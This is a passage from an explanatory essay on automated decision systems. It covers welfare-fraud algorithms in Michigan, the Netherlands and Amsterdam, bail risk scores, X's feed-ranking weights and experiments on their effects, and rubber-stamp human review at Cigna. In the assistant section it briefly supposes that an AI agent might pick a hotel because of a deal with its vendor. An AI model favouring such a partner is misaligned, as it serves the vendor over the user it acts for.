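Grant Bauserman's case went further than most, reaching the Michigan Supreme Court, which set out the facts in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). In December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it finally looked at the information he had sent, declared its findings "null and void", and returned the money.

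The usual figure for MiDAS's error rate, 93%, comes from an early state review of 22,427 automated decisions. The fuller review, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the computer made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 findings in cases it had referred to an investigator. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the cases, so it doesn't show how much the investigators helped.

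The state also said that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. This suggests MiDAS could find incorrect payments, but it was dreadful at identifying intent, which mattered because a finding of intent brought the fourfold penalty.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and by 2019 the state had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). Compensation for the harm reached far fewer people. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that victims could sue the state for damages, and a $20 million settlement won final approval in January 2024. More than 3,000 people can share it, according to the victims' law firm, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, in *Bauserman Class Action Settlement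 Granted Final Approval*. Dwyer (2022) reported that the settlement excludes anyone whose money the state first took before 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman sued.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office used a statistical model closer to modern AI. From 2013, the model picked out parents' applications for childcare allowance for staff to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as self-learning, meaning it adjusted the weight it gave each fact using past applications that officials had marked correct or incorrect. One of those facts was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The staff who checked high-scoring applications received no explanation of the score.

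Parents did not need Dutch citizenship to qualify, as long as they lived in the country lawfully. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax office's use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. The regulator also found that the office had failed to delete records of 1.4 million people's dual nationality, and in 2021 it fined the office €2.75 million.

Families were ruined mostly by decisions that officials, not the model, made after a check. Officials could demand a whole year's allowance back, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. They also stopped payments to entire groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency those parents used.

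The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* attributes "a leading role" in the affair to an algorithm, which seems too strong. The December 2020 parliamentary inquiry *Unprecedented Injustice* blamed the tax office, ministers, parliament and the courts, which had upheld the harsh repayment rule for years.

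In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, but only persistent work by lawyers, journalists and members of parliament revealed the full scale. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised each wronged parent at least €30,000.

These three cases support the first step of the overlord argument to different degrees. In Michigan the software reached the verdict by itself. Robodebt produced a debt unless the person disproved it. The Dutch model influenced whom officials examined, and people and laws mostly determined what happened after that.

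### Why most flagged people can be innocent

Even a much better system than Michigan's would have faced a problem that affects any search for something rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claimants commit fraud, and a system catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
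| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged people, or about 7%, are guilty, even though the system catches four in five fraudsters and correctly clears nine in ten honest people. There are 99 honest claimants for every fraudster, so a small error rate among the honest produces many errors.

More generally, if a share $b$ of claimants commit fraud (the base rate), and the system flags a share $t$ of the guilty and $f$ of the innocent, the chance that a flagged person is guilty is

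$$\frac{bt}{bt + (1-b)f}.$$

To make even half the flags in this example correct, the system would have to cut its error rate among honest claimants from 10% to about 0.8%. Overall accuracy is also misleading. The system in the table classifies 8,990 of 10,000 people correctly, or 89.9%, whereas a system that never flagged anyone would classify 99% correctly.

A fraud score is hard to assess without knowing what the agency does with a flag. A 7% hit rate might be acceptable if a flag leads to a friendly phone call, since checking 1,070 files to find 80 frauds is much better than checking 10,000 to find 100. The same hit rate is indefensible if the flag itself triggers a debt, as it did in Michigan when someone failed to answer.

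### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system

Amsterdam began designing a welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019, and tried to avoid the mistakes of earlier systems. The model was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which applications need investigation. If it flagged an application, investigators could ask for the applicant's bank statements and visit their home, though a flag did not mean rejection. According to a city official's figures, more than half of the existing investigations found no wrongdoing.

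The city opened the project to unusual scrutiny by consulting academics and welfare recipients, giving journalists its code, and running the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender or nationality. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model designed so that people can see how each fact affects the score. Anyone who scored above 0.56 would go to an investigator.

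The city trained the model on past investigations and then tested it on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Leaving out nationality had not made the results equal:

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, correctly or not | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
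| Flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests that it was unfair to Dutch applicants, because a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the second row, reasoning that each group should bear the same burden of unnecessary investigations.

It could not have equalised every measure of bias. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of each of two groups, but 50% of one group and 80% of the other need no investigation. A blameless person then has a 20% chance of being flagged in the first group and a 12.5% chance in the second. As long as the groups differ in this way and the model wrongly flags some people, at least one of these two measures has to be unequal. A more accurate model can improve several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports isn't quite right to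 say that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. But someone still has to make the political decision about which inequality to accept.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases involving applicants with non-Western nationalities counted less if investigators had found a problem and more if they hadn't. The city did the reverse for Western nationalities. The gap in wrongful flags nearly disappeared in testing.

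In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations went up, while the share that found a problem hardly changed. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training cases were marked as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. A low threshold would explain the extra flags but not why the bias reversed.

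The city's own project page on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It says that the pilot seemed to outperform the old method and reduced false positives, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because Lighthouse Reports relied on figures the city had calculated, some of which the city could not fully reproduce, and because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left no comparison group. Neither account shows that the system was fair, and the city abandoned the project.

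Amsterdam did avoid a disaster like Robodebt. It tested the model before relying on it, had staff review the flags, and stopped after a few months. These precautions helped the city recognize that the model was bad, but were much less effective in helping it build a good one.

Some welfare recipients thought the city shouldn't have tried at all. The Participation Council, an advisory committee that represents them, wrote in March 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was "disproportionate". Correcting for bias could not answer that objection. But the city's test of its caseworkers found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and dropping Smart Check left those biases in place.

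### The case against predicting people

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by the computer scientists Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and the information scientist Solon Barocas, argues that problems like Amsterdam's are inherent in a whole class of systems. It defines predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and making decisions about them based on those predictions. Robodebt does not meet this definition because it used no machine learning and made claims about the past.

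They identify seven recurring flaws, several of which are visible in Smart Check. A model learns to predict whatever its designers could measure, which may differ from what they care about. Amsterdam wanted to find unlawful claims, but its data recorded which cases investigators had considered worth pursuing, a judgement the city admitted was subjective. The people a model scores may also differ from the people in its training data, and it may work less well for some groups than for others.

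Even a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court might correctly predict that a defendant will miss a hearing without knowing whether that person needs to be jailed or just reminded by text message. People may also change their behaviour to get a better score without changing anything that matters. Those who receive a bad score often have no practical way to challenge it.

Some events may also be impossible to predict well. In *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes* (2020), Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 research teams detailed data on thousands of American families, collected over many years, and asked them to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades and whether the family would be evicted. The best models were only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables. More powerful AI may find patterns those teams missed, but it can't find information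 that the data doesn't contain, such as a future car accident.

Wang and colleagues conclude that because developers justify these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, they should have to show that they have dealt with the flaws before anyone uses the systems. This is a convincing argument for placing the burden of proof on developers, but an incomplete one for leaving decisions to people, because a caseworker who decides whose home to visit is also making a prediction, usually with no record of how accurate it was. Until 2007, Amsterdam avoided prediction by visiting every applicant's home, which was even-handed but intrusive for everyone.

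The legal scholars Yuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove object even to accurate predictions. In *The Prediction Society* (2025), which Solove summarises on TeachPrivacy, they argue that predictions rely on the future resembling the past and then help to make it so. If a bank refuses someone a loan because people like them tend to stay poor, the refusal may keep them poor, and the bank will train its next model on the result. They also worry about people who would have changed course unexpectedly, because models treat them as noise.

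Some predictions can never be proved wrong. A defendant who is in jail can't show that they would have turned up for trial. This is a serious problem for the defendant, and it also makes it hard for researchers to tell whether an algorithm would have made a better decision than the judge.

### Can statistics judge people better than people do?

The best-known attempt to solve that problem is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They studied about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. When judges there decided whether to release a defendant before trial, the law required them to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict that risk.

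The researchers got around the missing information by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others and that cases reach them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers know what happened to the lenient judge's 90, so they can use the algorithm to pick the ten riskiest and count those ten as jailed. If the remaining 80 miss fewer court dates than the 80 the strict judge released, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

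In a simulation, the algorithm chose much better than the judges. It could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could have done either while also reducing racial disparities. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court.

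This was a simulation on old cases, and later research has been mixed. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied Kentucky, which in 2011 began requiring judges to consider a risk score. Releases rose only a little, and the effect faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests also rose slightly. The judges' reluctance to use the scores may have been a bigger problem than the scores themselves.

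Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) that about 90% of judges in the court system they studied did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overruled its recommendations. The other 10% did better, so some judges apparently had useful information that the algorithm lacked. But in a randomised trial in Wisconsin, reported in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the score did not make judges' decisions more accurate. Following the score alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

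The tools differ a lot. Wisconsin used a short points-based scorecard, while Kleinberg's team used a much more complex model built on local data. Whether an algorithm judges defendants better or worse than people depends on the algorithm and the court, so general claims about "algorithms" are too broad to be useful. Outsiders often can't check how well a tool judges, because some vendors keep the formulas behind criminal risk scores secret.

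Bail is also an easier problem than welfare fraud in one respect, because the outcome being predicted is more common. About 15% of the released defendants in the New York data missed a court date, whereas the Amsterdam council put fraud at about 3% of applications. If a system catches 80% of the guilty and wrongly flags 10% of the innocent, as in the earlier example, about 59% of its flags would be correct at a base rate of 15%, compared with 20% at a base rate of 3%. A model accurate enough to advise a bail judge could still be wrong about most of the people it flags in a welfare office.

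## Ranking: systems that choose what people see

Ranking means putting items in order, such as posts in a feed or products in an online shop. A ranking system allocates attention, and it can do so without rejecting anyone, unlike a hiring screen, or flagging anyone for suspected fraud, unlike a fraud model. A post at position 500 is still on the platform, but hardly anyone scrolls far enough to see it, and its author may not know that anything happened to it.

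Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues measured how much a post's position matters in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). They gave volunteers a browser extension that moved certain hostile political posts further down their feeds on X (formerly Twitter). The extension deleted nothing, so volunteers could still reach the posts by scrolling, but they saw about 91% fewer of them than a control group did. When asked, about three-quarters of participants across all groups said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X.

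The median participant viewed 94 posts a day, so any post that moves up the feed pushes another one out of sight. No ordering is neutral, since even a feed that shows the newest posts first favours people who post often.

A feed affects the people who post as well as the people who read. Missing one post rarely matters to a reader. But for a journalist or a small shop, having their posts ranked low in everyone's feed is closer to a refusal, except that they receive no rejection letter and, unlike with an outright removal, have no decision to appeal.

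### How a feed works

X's "For You" feed is a convenient example because the company has published much of the code. A guide that X (2026) released with the code in May describes what happens when someone opens the app:

1. The system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, along with posts from strangers. To find the strangers' posts, it represents the user's history and each post as lists of numbers, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's.
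2. It discards duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.
3. A machine-learning model predicts how likely this user is to react to each remaining post in various ways, such as liking, replying to, reposting or reporting it.
4. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
5. It lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, adjusts the scores of posts from strangers, and sorts everything by score.
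6. A last check removes spam, gore and the like from the posts at the top.

The fourth step is a weighted sum,

$$S = \sum_k w_k p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour. X sets the weights.

Twitter first published its weights in 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), which uses them in a simulation of the platform, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply from a certain user, and gives post B a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. Ignoring all other reactions, the scores are

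$$A = 0.10 \times 0.5 + 0.005 \times 13.5 \approx 0.12$$

$$B = 0.04 \times 0.5 + 0.03 \times 13.5 \approx 0.43.$$

Post B ranks far higher, though the user is less than half as likely to like it. Nearly all of its score comes from the chance of a reply, and the formula weights an insulting reply the same as a thank-you.

The order depends on the exact weights. If a reply has weight $w$, post B ranks first when $0.02 + 0.03w > 0.05 + 0.005w$, that is, when $w$ is above 1.2. With a reply weight of 1, post A would rank first, even though replies would still count twice as much as likes. Knowing that a platform gives replies more weight than likes is therefore not enough to tell which of these two posts its users will see.

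### What X has published

Arvind Narayanan, one of the computer scientists who made the case against predictive optimisation, reviewed Twitter's 2023 code release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* He considered the engagement formula, which no major platform had published before, the most important part of the release. Twitter stored the formula and its weights separately from the code because platforms adjust their weights often. It had already changed the published file once by the time he wrote.

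Narayanan also explained that the code could not show why a particular person saw a particular post, because the ranking depends on models trained on users' behaviour, and releasing those models would have violated users' privacy. Even the parts that looked clear were easy to misread. The code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but this didn't mean that two to four times as many people would see them, and only Twitter could have measured how many more did.

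X replaced this system with one adapted from Grok-1, a language model, and published code for it on 20 January 2026. X's owner, Elon Musk, had promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The May release added a small trained model that outsiders could run. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, on the Russian site SecurityLab, that X released the working weights and code for filtering posts on 13 August.

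A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* says the August release made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger. X also added a page called "Under the Hood", where people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file showing whether X has labeled their account or posts. The file could help an author who suspects that X is hiding their posts, but it does much less for a reader who wants to know what they aren't seeing.

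The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author went through the August code with AI's help, describes a system that gathers a few thousand posts, selects 50 and shows 35. The model makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like still has a weight of 0.5, but the weight of a reply has dropped to 5. Copying a post's link has a weight of 20, and reporting the post has a weight of −234.

The weights multiply predictions about one reader, not counts of what other people have done, so the claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which people drew from the report weight, is wrong. But even a small predicted chance of a report can determine where a post ranks. Under the August weights, post B scores 0.17. If the model also predicts a 0.1% chance that this reader will report it, the score falls by 0.234 to −0.064, and the system places it below every post whose score isn't negative.

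Other rules come after the sum. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep only 75% of their score. For some original posts by people who follow the user back, the reply weight rises from 5 to 20. Suppose post A comes from such a person and post B from a stranger, and nobody is likely to report either. Then

$$A = 0.10 \times 0.5 + 0.005 \times 20 = 0.15$$

$$B = 0.75 \times (0.04 \times 0.5 + 0.03 \times 5) \approx 0.13.$$

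Post A now ranks first, although the predictions about this reader have not changed. X says in its guide to the May code that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", but numbers like 20 and 75% still give the company a lot of control over what spreads.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised to invite independent reviewers to check that the live system matches the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Gregor Wiedemann and other experts, cited in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, said that an AI model largely fills the feed and that it is unclear what data the model relies on. The August weights may be out of date, since Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported on 20 October that Musk had announced two changes to make the feed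 rely less on likes, reposts and replies.

### What engagement ranking promotes

Published code can show how X calculates a score, but measuring how the scores affect people requires experiments. Most of these compare a feed ranked by predicted engagement with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the first ten tweets in each user's engagement feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet.

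Tweets in the engagement feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical variation among chronological-feed tweets. If anger followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move an average tweet to about the 68th percentile. Tweets in the engagement feed also expressed more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD) and left users feeling worse about that side (0.17 SD). These are reactions to individual tweets, so they don't show whether anyone's views changed for long.

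Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, found that the X feed of summer 2023 also changed which kinds of account people saw. Some of their participants used a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds:

| Posts in the feed | Chronological | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
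| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts more than the share of liberal posts, although liberal posts remained more common in both feeds. The biggest political change was in posts from news organisations, whose share fell by more than half.

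### Whether feeds change opinions

In the first large experiment on whether feed ranking affects opinions, academics working with Meta moved a group of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. The results appeared in Science in 2023. According to a summary by Gauthier and colleagues, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in how polarised they were.

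That study tested only what happens when someone turns the algorithm off. Gauthier's team also tested what happens when someone turns it on, and did so without X's cooperation. They paid American X users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed.

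Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one made no significant difference to their political attitudes, as in the Meta study. But among the about 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed, those the researchers switched to the algorithmic one became more conservative than those who stayed. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. Of those switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change.

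The asymmetry likely arose because people exposed to the algorithm followed more accounts run by conservative activists. Someone who later switches to the chronological feed still sees posts from those accounts. By the end of the experiment, even the chronological feeds of people in the algorithmic group contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

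Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed have to look for it, so they may be unusual in ways that also affect how they respond to political posts. The shift also seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents. The experiment covered one platform in one summer, so it provides little evidence about TikTok, or about X since it replaced its ranking model.

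Piccardi's experiment changed the ranking itself. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. For a week, one group saw fewer of these posts and another saw more. Each had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished the study.

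Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. In either case, the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to more than four degrees. Participants also reported less anger while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey. Neither change measurably affected how much people used X, which suggests that a platform could reduce hostility without losing many users.

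The researchers designed these rankings themselves, so their result shows what a feed could do to people who see a lot of politics, not what X's own ranking was doing. In Gauthier's experiment, switching X's algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on hostility between parties.

### Whether users' own choices matter more

Critics have sometimes blamed feeds for what people chose themselves. Milli and colleagues give the example of YouTube. Studies found that many viewers reached extreme videos through links on other sites or through channels they already subscribed to, after researchers and journalists had often suggested that YouTube's recommendations led viewers there step by step.

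Comparing an engagement feed with a chronological one partly addresses this objection, because the chronological feed already reflects whom the user follows. But someone may follow a hundred accounts and really want to see the angriest posts from each, in which case the algorithm is giving them what they would have picked if they could.

This is why Milli's team also asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones in the study. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had selected, so clicks and replies seem to be a poor guide to what people say they want to read about politics. When the researchers built a feed from the tweets users said they valued, it contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that matched users' existing beliefs. People may also give more high-minded answers in a survey than they act on.

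Gauthier's results make the objection harder to state. If a feed influences whom people follow, their list of followed accounts partly reflects earlier rankings. The user's choices and the platform's influence can then both shape what appears on the screen, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused it.

Critics of the alarm have a stronger case about the size of the effects on opinion. Two degrees out of a hundred is small, and so is 0.12 SD, which would move an average person to about the 55th percentile on a bell curve. No experiment described here made people switch parties. But Gauthier's experiment lasted about seven weeks and Piccardi's feed changes lasted one, while people use feeds for years. The effects could build up over that time or level off after the first month.

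The first step of the overlord argument concerns what people see, and ranking has large effects on that. Moving a kind of post down the feed nearly eliminated it from view, and X's algorithm cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27% to 11%. A platform can control much of what its users see without having much control over what they think. Whether control over what people see amounts to authority is a separate question.

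### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act covers online platforms that use recommender systems, the law's term for software that suggests or orders content. A platform's terms and conditions must explain in plain language the main parameters behind its recommendations, why some matter more than others, and how users can change them. If the platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them easily where the content appears.

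Article 38 also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. A chronological feed of followed accounts is one way to comply.

A platform can meet the first duty and still leave out a good deal. It could explain in its terms that it predicts likes and replies and gives replies more weight because they start conversations. In the earlier example, that description fits both a reply weight of 1, which puts post A first, and a weight of 13.5, which puts post B first. Article 27 does not require platforms to disclose the weights, so X's voluntary release in August 2026 went further than the law in this respect.

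The second duty gives people a real choice, but Article 38 doesn't require the option without profiling to be the default. On X, a user has to switch from "For You" to "Following" by hand. Gauthier's survey gives some idea of how many people switch. In a country without such a law, 24% of active X users were on the chronological feed. They were slightly older and more educated than the others, and they used X more, so the figure for occasional users may be lower.

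In the same study, people who switched to the chronological feed saw more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets. Switching didn't change their political attitudes within seven weeks, perhaps because they kept the accounts the algorithm had led them to follow. If so, a choice of feed protects people best when they first join, before the algorithm has influenced whom they follow, and rules about the default feed would do more than rules requiring platforms to offer alternatives.

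The Act also requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits. Narayanan saw some hope in this because the effects of a feed depend on how users and software respond to each other. Nobody can study that interaction from the code alone.

### Assistants that return one answer

Users can compare, skip and scroll through the posts in a feed of 35, but an AI assistant that answers a question with one recommendation shows them no alternatives, so the item in second place gets no attention. If the assistant also makes the purchase, the user may not know what the alternatives were. Moneke (2026), writing about travel in *When AI Chooses What We Get to Choose*, argues that personalised systems shape what people notice as well as helping them choose.

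Such assistants are already common. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. Meta has a competing agent, Muse. CNA reported in October that Mark Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half.

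An assistant could serve its user better than a feed does, because the user can ask for what they want, such as a quiet hotel under €120, and engagement ranking ignores stated preferences of this kind. But many hotels may fit the request, and the assistant still has to pick one. It might favour the first result it reads, the best-written description, or a company that has a deal with the assistant's vendor. Usage figures for Dots or Muse don't show which of these it favours, and neither do the feed experiments, which measured how people respond to a list.

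Outsiders could test an assistant much as Privacy International tested recruitment software with identical CVs. They could repeat the same request many times, changing only the order of the hotels, then only the wording of the descriptions, and count how often the assistant's choice changed. An ordinary user makes the request once and receives a booking, so they have nothing to compare it with.

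## Whether a person who signs off is really deciding

The most common objection to the first step of the overlord argument is that the software only advises, and a person decides. Workday makes this objection when it says its tools don't make hiring decisions. If the objection is right, a hiring screen is more like a reference book than an authority, and the recruiter who consulted it is responsible for the outcome.

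Most employers seem to keep a person involved. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey by the firm Resume Builder in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. But human review includes both reading every CV and selecting all the low-graded applicants and clicking "reject".

### From full automation to independent judgement

Full automation, at one end of the scale, means an output takes effect without anyone looking at it, as when Michigan's MiDAS software issued fraud findings by itself. Independent judgement, at the other end, means a person examines the facts and could reach a conclusion without the software. Default acceptance lies between them. A person formally approves each output, but it goes through unless they find a reason to stop it, and they have little time or encouragement to look for one.

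The same product can fall anywhere between advising a person and deciding for them. A recruiter with 20 applications can read every CV before looking at the software's grades, while one with 2,400 will probably open only those marked "strong". A vendor can therefore truthfully say that it designed a tool to advise, even if some of its customers let the tool decide.

To place a real system on the scale, it helps to know how long the reviewer spends on each case, what information they have, whether they are free to depart from the output, and how often they do.

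A reviewer who spends three seconds on a file can't have read it, and even one who spends ten minutes may just agree with the software. Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies algorithms in government, says reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green*).

A reviewer who sees only a score has nothing to check it against. The Dutch tax officials who examined high-scoring childcare claims at least had the parents' files, but they didn't know why the model had picked those parents. Permission to overrule the software may also mean little in practice if an employer makes staff write a justification each time, or gives them a daily target that they will miss if they overrule it often.

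How often a reviewer overrules the software is the easiest of the four to measure, but it can mislead. Suppose the software gets 10 of every 100 cases wrong. One reviewer overrules it five times, always correctly, so five errors remain. Another overrules it ten times, correcting five errors but reversing five correct decisions, so there are still ten errors, as many as the software made on its own.

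More generally, if the software is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its errors but wrongly overrules a share $w$ of its correct outputs, review reduces the number of errors only when

$$ec > (1-e)w.$$

As the software improves, it gets harder for human review to do more good than harm. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases and the reviewer catches half of those, the reviewer can wrongly overrule only about 0.5% of the correct outputs before the review does more harm than good. A reviewer who very rarely overrules the software could therefore be inattentive, or could be sensibly accepting the outputs of good software.

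A more direct test is to change the recommendation and see whether the decision changes with it. If a manager rejects a candidate when the software recommends rejection and accepts the same candidate when it recommends acceptance, the software determined the result, even though the manager signed off on it.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a system that the American health insurer Cigna calls PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments that it accepts for particular illnesses. The software flags claims for tests or treatments that aren't on the list for the patient's illness, and a company doctor signs the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

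At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. Even if she had spent eight hours a day on them for 40 days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

The system also does badly on information. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not open patients' files. Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases, which gave them little encouragement to consider each one carefully. How often doctors chose to pay flagged claims is unknown, because the spreadsheet the reporters saw counted only denials.

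People at Cigna made their decisions earlier, when they chose what went on the list. In 2014 officials considered adding a test for nerve damage that Cigna had been paying for without review. They estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and they added it. Humans had therefore decided not to pay for the test in certain circumstances, but none of them decided whether a particular patient had needed it.

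Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and told ProPublica that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also says that PxDx does not deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment, and that the process uses neither AI nor an algorithm. Even without AI or an algorithm, software that checks claims against a list is an automated decision system if the result determines who pays the bill.

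Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and Judge Dale Drozd ruled on the company's motion to dismiss at the end of March 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the patients revise them. He also let them continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties to them. Their health plan said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports Cigna's argument that PxDx met this requirement because doctors controlled it. Drozd replied that the plan's wording did not mean an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

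The ruling concerned what one plan had promised, at a stage when the judge had to take the patients' allegations as true. A plan that openly limited payment for the test to listed conditions would have been harder to attack on this ground. The two sides have since exchanged most of their documents and questioned several witnesses, and the trial is set for 30 November 2027. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August 2026, names two remaining plaintiffs and states that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. It proposed deadlines of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask permission to represent a wider class and 11 January 2027 for Cigna to respond.

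### An experiment with biased recommendations

Cigna's doctors had no files and almost no time. People who have files and more time may still follow the software because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong.

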